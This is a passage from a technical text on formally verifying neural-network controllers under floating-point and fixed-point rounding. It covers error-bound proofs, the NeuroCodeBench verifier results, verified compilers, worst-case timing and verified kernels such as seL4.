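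The networks that choose among fixed actions need a different kind of argument. They select the action with the highest score, so a tiny error can change the decision when the top scores are nearly tied. If each score can be off by δ = 0.01, the bound for the three-action cruise controller, any action within 0.02 of the top score might be selected. The proof has to show that every such action is safe.

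| Network | ReLU units | Proof in real arithmetic | Proof with errors up to δ | Word length if uniform | Bits saved by mixing | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, acceleration | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 3.7% | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.1% | 579 |
| "Do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 6.2% | 655 |
| "Do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 5.2% | 656 |

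Allowing for errors made the proof take between 1.02 and 4.6 times as long, which is acceptable for something an engineer does once per network. Choosing the formats took one and a half to two hours per network, longer than the proof.

The savings are smaller than the robot's. Mixing word lengths cut the latency of the three-action controller by 0.7 per cent and did not change the latency of the other three controllers. Daisy needed 32 bits to guarantee even an error below 1.0 for the first network. The actual rounding error is probably far smaller, because Daisy assumes the worst case at every operation and has to reserve integer bits for ranges that may be much too wide. Aster was not an alternative, because its solver limits it to 32 bits and Teuber and colleagues judged its range estimates too imprecise for deeper networks.

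Even so, each of the four implementations has a guarantee with no time limit. On an FPGA running at 100 megahertz, the slowest would compute its answer in under 7 microseconds. The collision-avoidance result covers only two of that system's networks, and the full set is unsafe even without rounding.

### The same division over a finite time

Engineers without an envelope can split the work in the same way using reachability analysis. *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) presents Nexus, a tool that adds an error bound to the network's output in every control cycle and computes the reachable states with an existing analyser, POLAR-Express. If all the reachable states are safe, Nexus gives Aster the error bound and the range of each state variable across those states. The engineer therefore does not have to guess the input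 ranges on which the format depends.

One example is a pendulum balancing on a cart. All four state variables must stay within ±0.2 for one second, or 20 control cycles. With an error bound of 0.00001, the analysis proved that they do and that the cart's position stays between 0.07 and 0.11. The resulting code took 14 clock cycles.

Harikishan and colleagues tested Nexus on 12 controllers with 60 to 20,800 parameters. At an error bound of 0.001, Nexus proved seven systems safe and produced code for five. At 0.00001, it proved eight safe and produced code for seven, in 3 to 66 seconds each. The eighth was a car that has to climb a hill, which Nexus had classed as unsafe at the looser bound. Nexus produced code for a cruise controller with five hidden layers only at the stricter bound. The run at the looser bound stored the inputs with 20 fractional bits instead of 32, and their rounding error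 grew too much through the network.

Nexus reported the two largest systems as unsafe and could not complete the analysis for two others. Its guarantee also covers only the analysed period, so after one second the pendulum may leave the computed ranges and the numbers in its controller may overflow. An invariant avoids this problem only if it bounds every input, because a fixed-point format has a limited range. The condition p ≥ 0 alone would not be enough for the robot, so its proof is limited to distances up to 100 metres.

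### Verifying the quantised network directly

A verifier could instead analyse the quantised network, treating every number as a string of bits. This needs no δ and wastes no margin, which matters for controllers whose safety depends on the pattern of their rounding errors, such as the linear one with a gain of 0.5625.

Verifying the quantized network directly is harder, however. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the specification is also a formula about bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying a ReLU network in real arithmetic is NP-complete, and most researchers believe that PSPACE includes problems harder than any in NP. These are worst-case results, so a particular small network may still be quick to verify.

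For a closed loop, the form of the specification is a more immediate obstacle. A condition on braking distance is a polynomial in real numbers, and Teuber and colleagues note that tools for quantised networks, which work with bits, cannot accept such conditions. These tools also usually check only what a network outputs for a given input and do not model the physical system.

A tighter bound on the quantization error allows fewer bits for the same δ, so researchers are also trying to improve the bound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) handles rounding and the clipping of values that are too large in a single step. On ACAS Xu networks with small input regions, its error bounds were 70 to 85 per cent narrower on average than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, and took 65 to 80 per cent less time to compute. The gains varied with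 the number of bits, and QEBVerif's bounds were tighter on larger regions. Performance on larger regions matters for controllers, because a proof over unlimited time has to cover the whole operating range.

A formula for the required number of bits would be even more convenient than a search. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) reports that no generally applicable formula exists, and seeks one for networks that compute their output by solving an equation with a unique solution.

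### What the guarantee still depends on

The margin δ covers errors in the controller's output but not in the equations of motion, so the plant model still has to be right. For the acceleration controller and the two collision-avoidance networks, Teuber and colleagues perturbed only the output. Those proofs also assume accurate sensors and, because all of δ was given to Daisy, an actuator that does exactly what the code commands.

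The trusted base also includes several software tools. KeYmaera X relies on Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, for real arithmetic. The network check uses N3V, a verifier that calls two general solvers and another network verifier. An unsafe controller could pass verification because of a mistake in any of these tools, in Daisy's error analysis or, for Nexus, in POLAR-Express, Aster or SCIP.

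Daisy cannot process loops or arrays, so Teuber and colleagues wrote one program to unroll the network before tuning and another to restore the loops afterwards. They describe no separate check that the final C++ file computes what Daisy analysed. A commercial compiler from Xilinx then turns the C++ code into a circuit. The clock cycles in the table come from that compiler's report, not from measurements on a chip.

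## Verifying the source code of a neural network

Daisy proved its rounding bounds for an unrolled version of each controller, but the chip runs a version with the loops restored. Verifying the code that goes onto the device would avoid this mismatch. C code fixes the operations, their order and their number formats, so a verifier that models the code bit by bit is sound in practice, provided the compiler and the chip preserve the program's meaning.

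### From a network to a formula

Engineers who run networks on microcontrollers already translate them to C. The tools onnx2c and keras2c turn a trained network into plain C, with the weights as constant arrays and the layers as loops. Manino and colleagues used both tools to build a benchmark for software verifiers, partly because mainstream machine-learning libraries behave inconsistently across platforms.

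To state a property, an engineer adds a short main program. For the robot with the network f(p) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 2) and half a second between decisions, it could look like this:

```
float p = any_float();
assume(p >= 0 && p <= 100);
float v = relu(p) - relu(p - 2);
if (!(v >= 0 && p - 0.5f * v >= 0)) error();
```

Here any_float() stands for every value the type can hold, and assume() discards values outside the range of interest. The property holds if no remaining value makes the program call error().

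Bounded model checking starts by unrolling the program's loops. In most programs the verifier has to stop at some limit, but the loops of a feedforward network run a fixed number of times, so unrolling loses nothing. The verifier then gives each intermediate result its own variable and adds the negation of the property:

0 ≤ p ≤ 100, a = p ⊖ 2, v = max(p, 0) ⊖ max(a, 0), and either v < 0 or p ⊖ (0.5 ⊗ v) < 0.

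A circled sign means the operation followed by rounding to single precision. Every variable is a string of 32 bits, and every circled sign expands into Boolean constraints that determine each bit of the rounded result. A solver searches for bits that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they give a distance at which the controller breaks its safety condition. If it shows that there are none, the property holds for every input in the range, even with rounding.

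The upper limit on p matters because rounding errors can grow with p. In real arithmetic, this network never commands more than 2 metres per second, however far away the wall is. In single precision, the device cannot store p − 2 exactly when p = 33,554,436, so it rounds the result to p − 4 and commands 4 metres per second. A faulty sensor could report such a number, although no corridor is that long.

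### A function that should never decrease

Some networks use the SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1), because it needs less computation than smoother alternatives. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues show that it can decrease in single precision. It returns 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at the third single-precision number above 15.

The cause is a change in spacing. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring single-precision values are 2^−20 apart, but from 16 to 32 they are 2^−19 apart. Adding 1 to a number just above 15 takes it into the coarser range, and every other sum has to be rounded:

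| Input | Input plus 1, exactly | Input plus 1, as stored | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000095 | 16.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The exact function rises by about 2^−28 from one row to the next, which is a sixteenth of the smallest change the output format can represent. Rounding the denominator therefore determines whether the computed value goes up or down.

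An error of 0.00000006 is harmless by itself, but it can break a proof that relies on the function never decreasing. A verifier might bound SoftSign over an interval by computing it at the two ends. Between the inputs in the first and last rows of the table, this would give a lower bound of 0.9375 and a smaller upper bound, so the output range would be empty. Whether such an error grows large enough to matter depends on the rest of the network, and finding out requires analyzing the whole program.

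### Eight verifiers, 912 programs

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which Manino and colleagues released in 2025 and updated in 2026, measures how well existing software verifiers can verify neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, from single maths functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property to be verified holds in 450 of them and fails in 462.

The benchmark needs labels that do not come from the tools under test. For functions of one variable, Manino and colleagues tried every possible 32-bit input. For other programs, they built networks whose label follows from the construction, for instance by encoding a logical formula that they knew had a solution. Labels are less certain for the 125 safe programs taken from VNN-COMP, because they depend on verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

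Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. Manino and colleagues used the versions and settings that the tools' developers had submitted to the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition. (They also develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools, but made no changes to it for the study.)

| Verifier | Correctly proved safe | Correctly found a violation | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
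|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 per cent. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts (371) and the most incorrect ones (121). ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones.

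All of CBMC's errors are false alarms. They waste an engineer's time, but CBMC supplies the input that supposedly breaks the property, so the engineer can run the program on it and see that nothing goes wrong. PeSCo was the only unsound tool on this benchmark. In all ten of its errors, it declared a faulty program safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm because a false proof comes with no input to check.

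The first column of numbers matters most to someone who wants a guarantee. ESBMC has the highest figure in that column, having proved 76 of the 450 safe programs safe (17 per cent).

### From single layers to whole networks

Most of the successes come from fragments of networks:

| Programs | Number | Correct, average of all eight | Correct, ESBMC | Correct, CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 72 | 69 |
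| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 27 | 23 |
| Maths functions | 58 | 16% | 25 | 22 |
| Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 16 | 55 |
| Networks encoding logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 16 | 41 |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 6 | 45 |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted inputs | 80 | 5.9% | 0 | 36 |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | 3% | 0 | 80 |
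| Probability-density networks | 35 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The single layers in the first row handle only 2 to 10 numbers at a time. The reinforcement-learning controllers, which balance a pole, fly an aircraft in formation or dock a lunar lander, come closest to what a real device would run. They have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and only CBMC solved any of the verification tasks for them.

Among networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, every network that ESBMC proved safe had layers four units wide, although it found violations in some of the larger ones. By Manino and colleagues' size formula, a network with layers four units wide has between 69 and 77 parameters. An ACAS Xu network, which real-arithmetic verifiers now handle routinely, has about 13,000.

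Much of this difference comes from having to model exact bits. One single-precision multiplication combines two 24-bit numbers, which takes up to 576 one-bit products, and a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs contains 4,096 multiplications. A real-arithmetic verifier can treat the same layer as one linear function, and it can treat the whole network as linear once it has fixed the signs of the ReLU inputs. Rounding after every operation destroys this linearity. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds to floating-point code, which would restore some of the linear structure.

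### Maths functions without a fixed meaning

Functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent, which many networks use, are also hard for verifiers to handle. A C program calls them from the standard library through math.h, so its own source code does not determine what they return.

The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires correct rounding for basic operations such as addition, multiplication and square root. It only recommends that languages provide functions like the exponential, but any conforming version must round correctly. The C99 standard is looser and leaves the accuracy of arithmetic and library functions to each implementation. The same source file can therefore produce different outputs on two devices that both comply with C99. The newer C23 standard tries to bring math.h into line with IEEE 754.

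Verifiers deal with this in different ways. 2LS rejects programs that contain such functions. CBMC usually assumes the function can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This assumption is safe for a proof but produces false alarms, because the solver can pick a value that no real library would return.

Manino and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by adding the source code of a specific library to each program. They used MUSL, whose functions are accurate but not always correctly rounded, and CORE-MATH, whose functions are correctly rounded. With MUSL, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while the number of correct verdicts hardly changed. But ESBMC dropped from 162 correct verdicts to 147 and gave its first three false alarms, PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, and UAutomizer no longer returned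 any verdicts.

A proof that includes MUSL's code applies only to devices that use MUSL. The benchmark's labels for these programs assume correct rounding, so some labels may be wrong for a particular library.

### Exchange formats without a fixed meaning

Translating a network to C resolves a similar ambiguity one step earlier, because an ONNX file does not specify the order of additions and onnx2c has to choose one. Manino and colleagues saw the effect when they reran known counterexamples from VNN-COMP on the translated networks. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

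Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX also has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution, the core operation of most image networks, in a single sentence, and for some other operations it refers the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Programmers also make choices that no file records. For example, before applying softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, they often subtract a constant from every score to avoid overflow. This doesn't change the result in real arithmetic, but it changes the rounding.

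In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues reported the same weakness in VNN-LIB, the format for properties, whose syntax and semantics had not been formally defined. Without these definitions, nobody can prove that a tool reads a file correctly. A working group is drafting a version of ONNX for safety-related systems, and Ladner and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper on a second version of VNN-LIB, subtitled *Rigorous Foundations for Neural Network Verification*.

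### Uneven progress

Because SV-COMP keeps old versions of its tools, Manino and colleagues could run nine years of ESBMC on the same 912 programs. These are the results for seven of the versions:

| ESBMC version | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
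| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops of any length, and 40 per cent of that version's "safe" verdicts were false. The bug went unnoticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench exposed it. When that benchmark entered SV-COMP in 2024, the developers of several other tools also corrected many wrong results before the competition.

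Version 2.0 joined SV-COMP in 2026 and had less effect. Some tools improved, but ESBMC solved fewer programs than in either of the two previous years and ran out of time on the other 798.

The 2022 bug also shows why a verifier's verdict alone is weak evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend that verifiers supply a proof that a small, separate program can check. The network verifier Marabou already produces such proofs, but its built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. A separate checker written in Imandra, a functional language that supports formal proofs, uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

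### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that faster algorithms alone will not solve these problems. Training, specification, verification and deployment each use their own representation of the network, and no formal link connects these representations. Programming-language researchers have long worked on such links, for example through type systems and compilers that preserve a program's meaning.

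Cordeiro and colleagues consider two remedies for the implementation gap equally acceptable. Researchers can verify the actual program, which is the aim of NeuroCodeBench, or verify the idealised network and then prove that the guarantee carries over to the program.

Their preferred long-term solution is a single language with dependent types for the whole process. A dependent type can include a value or a condition, such as "a list of exactly 10 numbers" or "a number between 0 and 1", and the compiler rejects any program that does not meet it. If a specification assumed that the order of additions never matters, a program using floating-point numbers would fail to compile, and the designer would have to find a weaker assumption that floating point satisfies. This approach would take a lot of work, because every outside library would need its own proof or a verified replacement, and machine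 learning depends on very large libraries.

In the short term, Cordeiro and colleagues think it more realistic to keep today's tools and define formal interfaces between them. Each tool would state precisely what it guarantees and, ideally, supply a proof. Developers of critical software already work this way with languages such as SPARK. But in their table comparing the options, Cordeiro and colleagues mark only the single language as closing the implementation gap. Formal interfaces would also help with a separate difficulty by letting a specification use concepts such as speed or stopping distance instead of the raw numbers a network receives.

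### Networks inside a proof assistant

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt so far at a single language. A user writes a network once, in a style similar to PyTorch, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean can then interpret the definition over real numbers for proofs, over intervals for bounds, or over single-precision numbers for execution.

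TorchLean includes a bit-level model of single-precision arithmetic for execution. George and colleagues proved that, as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined, each of the model's basic operations gives the real-number result rounded once. Theorems about the idealised network and the rounded one can therefore refer to the same definition, with no ONNX file in between.

TorchLean's speed is a serious obstacle. In one test, which refined a neural controller by searching for states that violate its stability condition, a search step took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean's built-in bounds are also weaker than those of a dedicated external verifier. On 30 properties of a digit classifier, TorchLean proved 6, while the verifier found bounds strong enough for 13.

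To run at a practical speed, TorchLean uses the processor's own floating-point arithmetic or routines for graphics processors, and Lean cannot reason about either. Even the check of those 30 properties used the processor's arithmetic. George and colleagues list these dependencies as assumptions. The proof therefore covers a very slow program, and the claim that a fast version behaves the same way still rests on testing or trust.

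George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) aim to make exact arithmetic faster with *FloatLib*, a Lean library that contains several fast software routines for each operation. They proved that each routine returns exactly what the specification requires for every input, including infinities and undefined values. They also compared the library's binary arithmetic with an independent test suite on more than 102 million cases and found no differences. The library ran up to 116 times as fast as Universal, an unverified library for unusual number formats, but was slower in some cases than MPFR, a widely used library for high-precision arithmetic. FloatLib does the arithmetic in software, so its proofs do not extend to a chip's floating-point unit. The proofs could suit a small controller whose processor has no such unit, if someone connected them to the code the controller runs.

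### Exact bits or an error bound

An engineer who needs a guarantee today can either check the program at the level of individual bits or add a margin for rounding error to a proof about the idealised network.

The error bound can be applied to much larger networks than the bit-precise proof. Murray's certifier handles networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers, the largest of which has more than 1.5 million weights in its first layer alone. The two results concern different properties, but that does not explain the gap between 1.5 million weights and 77. Because the bound does not depend on the order of additions, it also holds when the library or hardware changes, provided the rounding rules stay the same, whereas a bit-precise proof covers a single program.

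An error bound is not enough to prove a property that leaves no margin for error, such as that a function never decreases. Murray's theory also requires activation functions that introduce no rounding, so it covers ReLU but not the hyperbolic tangent or SoftSign. Covering those would require a bound on the error of each function, and the C99 standard provides none for library functions.

An error bound also does not detect ordinary mistakes in the code. George and colleagues list wrong array shapes, padding conventions and data layouts as typical bugs in machine-learning software. A network with such a bug can run without any error message and still compute a different function from the one in the proof. A bit-precise check of the C program would catch the bug if it broke the property. Software verifiers also routinely look for memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, in programs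 much larger than a controller. NeuroCodeBench does not test that ability, so the verifiers' poor scores on it are no reason to skip the check for memory errors.

A controller with a single input can be verified more simply, by running it on every possible value. The robot's network reads one 32-bit number, so it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If each run takes a microsecond, a program can try them all in 72 minutes, and the result is a proof that needs no solver. With two such inputs, the scan would take more than 580,000 years. Manino and colleagues used an exhaustive scan to label their polynomial networks, covering every storable value from −2 to 3. Running the scan on the device itself would also test the compiler's output and the chip's arithmetic.

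Of these methods, only the error bound currently works for a controller with several inputs and more than a few hundred parameters. Bit-precise tools can still check the parts where exact behaviour matters, such as activation functions, number conversions and single layers. ESBMC gave the correct verdict for 72 of the 86 single-layer programs. An engineer could combine such results into a proof about the whole network, but would have to write the argument connecting the layers, because none of the eight verifiers constructs it automatically.

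## Compilers, timing and hardware

The verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested analyse C code, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions before a processor can run it. On many devices, an operating system then decides when those instructions run. The chip takes time to execute them and occasionally produces an error. A proof about the source code does not cover the translation, the timing or the hardware errors.

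### What a verified compiler guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). Its main theorem, semantic preservation, applies when the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error. Under those conditions, any observable behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program could have had. Observable behaviour means the values the program reads from sensors and sends to motors, and whether the program stops.

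If every speed that the robot's C program can output satisfies p − Tv ≥ 0, so does every speed that the program outputs once CompCert has compiled it. CompCert also gives each floating-point operation one fixed meaning and keeps the operations in their source-code order, so a bit-precise proof about the C program still holds after compilation.

CompCert's theorem applies only to programs without undefined behaviour. The C standard assigns no result to some errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and a compiler may then produce anything. An engineer who relies on CompCert therefore has to rule out these errors first. The theorem also stops at assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, which leaves the assembler and the linker in the trusted base. It does not cover execution time, so it would still hold if CompCert made every program a thousand times slower.

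*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

Testing suggests that verifying the CompCert compiler made it more reliable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. In CompCert they found a few such errors, all in parts that the proof did not cover at the time.

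CakeML, which Kumar, Myreen and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a verified compiler for a functional language. Its correctness theorem extends to machine code but allows the compiled program to stop early if memory runs out. A motor controller that stops early leaves the motor running at the last commanded speed.

### What other compilers change

Most devices run code from compilers without such a theorem. Even when these compilers work as intended, they may change a program's rounding.

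Compilers commonly change a program's numerical results by using a fused multiply-add, one instruction that computes a·b + c and rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and a program checks whether x·x − 1.49 ≥ 0. For x = 1.22, the exact product is 1.4884. Two separate instructions round it to 1.49, subtract 1.49 and get 0, so the check succeeds. The fused instruction subtracts from the unrounded product and gets −0.0016, so the check fails. The fused result is more accurate, but a proof that assumes two roundings applies to a different calculation. GCC, a widely used C compiler, fuses operations by default on processors that have the instruction, though an engineer can switch this off. A separate option, usually called "fast math", also lets the compiler reorder sums and assume that undefined values never occur.

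Besides making these intended changes, compilers can have bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) lists the Rust compiler among the programs in which an AI model recently found unknown bugs. Many engineers choose Rust because its compiler rejects most memory errors. Verifiers can have bugs too, and the list includes the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

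### Compilers for neural networks

A deep-learning compiler, such as TVM or NVIDIA's TensorRT, starts from the network file instead of C code and has much more freedom than a C compiler to change the computation. It can merge neighbouring layers into one operation or fold a scaling layer into the weights before it. It can also time several convolution routines on the target machine and keep the fastest, so two builds from the same file may round differently.

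Some of these tools also lower the precision. On NVIDIA graphics processors from 2020 onwards, the PyTorch library by default lets convolutions use TF32, a format that keeps 10 fractional bits of each input instead of 23. This raises the largest relative rounding error of an input from 2^−24 to 2^−11, a factor of 8,192. A certificate like Murray's, with a rounding term calculated for single precision, would not apply to a network run this way, even though every number in the program still has the type "32-bit float".

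*NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) searches for outright errors by generating random but valid networks, compiling each one, and comparing its output with a reference run. It also searches for inputs that keep the numbers in a normal range, because a network that outputs infinity or "undefined" everywhere would hide any difference. It found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, of which the maintainers had confirmed 58 and fixed 51 by publication. These bugs show that compiling a finished network file can still produce a wrong program, but the count doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary networks, because the random ones use unusual combinations of operations.

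For safety-critical devices, some researchers prefer a generator that optimises less. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) present *ACETONE*, which translates a trained feedforward network into plain C that preserves the trained model's meaning and remains traceable to it. They designed the code so that a separate tool can bound its running time. An engineer could then compile the C with CompCert, leaving the generator as the main unproved step between the network and the assembly code.

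### A decision that arrives late

Neither compiler theorem limits how long a program takes, yet every proof about the robot assumes a new decision at least every T seconds.

If the controller uses all the speed its envelope permits, then p = Tv, and a cycle that overruns by 20 per cent takes the robot 0.2Tv past the wall's position. For example, at 0.8 metres from the wall with T = 0.5 seconds, the permitted speed is 1.6 metres per second. In 0.6 seconds the robot would travel 0.96 metres, 16 centimetres too far. A speed error of 1/256 metre per second, the smallest step in a fixed-point format with 8 fractional bits, changes the distance travelled per cycle by only about 2 millimetres.

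The small network f(p) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 2) has more slack. At the speeds it commands, the robot needs at least 1 second to reach the wall, so the network is safe for every T up to 1 second, although the earlier proof used 0.5. An engineer can justify a larger T by repeating the network check with that value, which takes little work. For a network that commands speeds closer to the limit, the check would fail, and the engineer would have to retrain the network or find a faster chip.

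The robot's model also assumes that the calculation takes no time. In reality, the robot keeps its previous speed until the new command is ready. If the network needs 50 milliseconds, a robot driving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres under an outdated command. Designers often handle this by releasing each command after a fixed delay, even if the calculation finishes early, and including that delay in the plant model.

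### Bounding the execution time

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a given device, for any input and any starting state of the hardware. Measurement gives only a lower bound, which is the time of the slowest run observed. An analyser gets an upper bound by finding the longest path through the compiled program and adding up the worst time for each instruction, based on a model of the processor.

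A feedforward neural network performs the same multiplications for every input, which makes the first half of this task easier. Most of the difficulty comes from the hardware.

A processor reads numbers from a small, fast memory called a cache if they are there, and otherwise waits for the main memory, which can take a hundred times as long. A network's weights may not all fit in the cache, and whether a particular weight is there depends on what the processor loaded before. The analyser therefore has to track the possible contents of the cache through the whole program or assume that every access is slow. That assumption gives a safe bound on the running time, but the bound may be many times longer than any real run. Some processors also take much longer to calculate with numbers very close to zero. This is one reason machine-learning libraries replace such numbers with zero, the practice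 that broke an assumption in Murray's theory.

A bound on running time is harder to find for a processor with several cores, because the cores share memory and often part of the cache. Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *DeepPicar*, using a small car they built that steers itself with a neural network. The network has about 250,000 parameters and the same architecture as the one in an NVIDIA research car. All the cheap embedded computers they tried could run the control loop at 20 cycles a second or faster, but the loop took up to 11.6 times as long when other programs competed for memory. Giving the network its own share of the cache did not help, but limiting how fast the other programs could access memory did.

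A car's controller that passes every timing test when it runs alone could therefore miss deadlines once a video recorder runs on the same computer. Analyzing only the controller's code cannot rule this out, because other programs cause the delay.

Timing is even harder to analyse on graphics processors. They run thousands of small tasks in parallel, and their manufacturers publish little about how the hardware schedules them, so an analyser has no reliable model. Timing is much easier to analyse on an FPGA. The fixed-point controllers that Teuber and colleagues generated, for example, run on dedicated circuits and share nothing with other programs, so their execution time can be counted in clock cycles.

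### Controllers that tolerate missed deadlines

A designer who cannot guarantee every deadline can instead prove that the control loop tolerates a limited number of misses. The proof typically assumes a weakly hard deadline, meaning that at most m of any K consecutive decisions are late. It also depends on what the actuator does when no new command arrives, which is usually either to apply nothing or to hold the last command.

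The difference is visible in the plant from the chapter on fixed-point synthesis, x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with the controller u = −0.625x. The table shows the state over consecutive misses after a successful decision at x = 1, ignoring rounding.

| Missed decisions after the first | State if the actuator applies nothing | State if it holds the last command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.688 |
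| 2 | 1.97 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 2.95 | −0.016 |
| 4 | 4.43 | −0.648 |
| 5 | 6.64 | −1.60 |

With the hold rule, the loop tolerates any pattern of misses with no more than four in a row. After each successful decision, |x| stays below its value at that decision, so the requirement |x| ≤ 1 also holds. With the other rule, a single miss near the limit breaks the requirement. Stability alone needs four successful decisions for each miss, since 0.875³ × 1.5 is slightly above 1 and 0.875⁴ × 1.5 is 0.88.

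For the robot, applying no input is better than holding the last speed, because it stops the robot before it hits the wall. A simple hardware timer that cuts the motor after T seconds without a new command would make the safety proof independent of the network's execution time, as long as the motor stops at once. Stopping is not a safe default for an aircraft, though, so a designer has to work out the right rule for each plant.

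### What a verified kernel adds

Larger devices run several programs at once, and an operating-system kernel divides the processor and memory among them. An error in the kernel can break any of these programs. In an infusion pump, for example, a kernel error might let the code that handles wireless messages overwrite the weights of the neural network that chooses the dose.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented in 2009. They proved that its C code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows. This rules out crashes, buffer overflows and other undefined behaviour inside the kernel. Later proofs showed that a program can change another program's memory only if the system's configuration allows it, so with the right configuration the pump's wireless code could not change the weights. The proof does not cover device drivers, which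 run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, and it assumes that the hardware works as documented. Memory protection does not prevent the kind of slowdown seen in DeepPicar, because a program can delay another through a shared cache without writing to its memory.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is roughly half a working day per line of C.

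In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that runs on several cores at once. AI agents wrote the proof under their direction in 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the trusted base contains a detailed model of a RISC-V computer instead of the compiler, assembler and linker. The model includes caches for address translation, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures.

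One of their theorems guarantees that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the only text the system can produce in response is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This holds however the cores' memory accesses interleave, and files survive a power cut. The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel, and one bug in the official RISC-V model.

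The theorem allows the system to print nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved only safety properties, which limit what the system may do, and not liveness properties, which would require it to do something eventually. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. A controller needs a stronger guarantee than liveness, because it must respond within T seconds. A kernel could satisfy this theorem and never run the robot's control program again, which would be as dangerous as a kernel crash.

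### From an application down to the processor

In a proof of a whole device, what the proof of one layer assumes must be established by the proof of the next. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) does this for a networked light switch, which receives packets over Ethernet and turns a light on or off. Its application, network driver, compiler and RISC-V processor are all defined in one proof assistant, and a single theorem covers them together. The theorem states that, whatever packets arrive, the device's inputs and outputs so far form the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows. Attackers therefore cannot take over the device with a malformed packet, as they do with many connected products.

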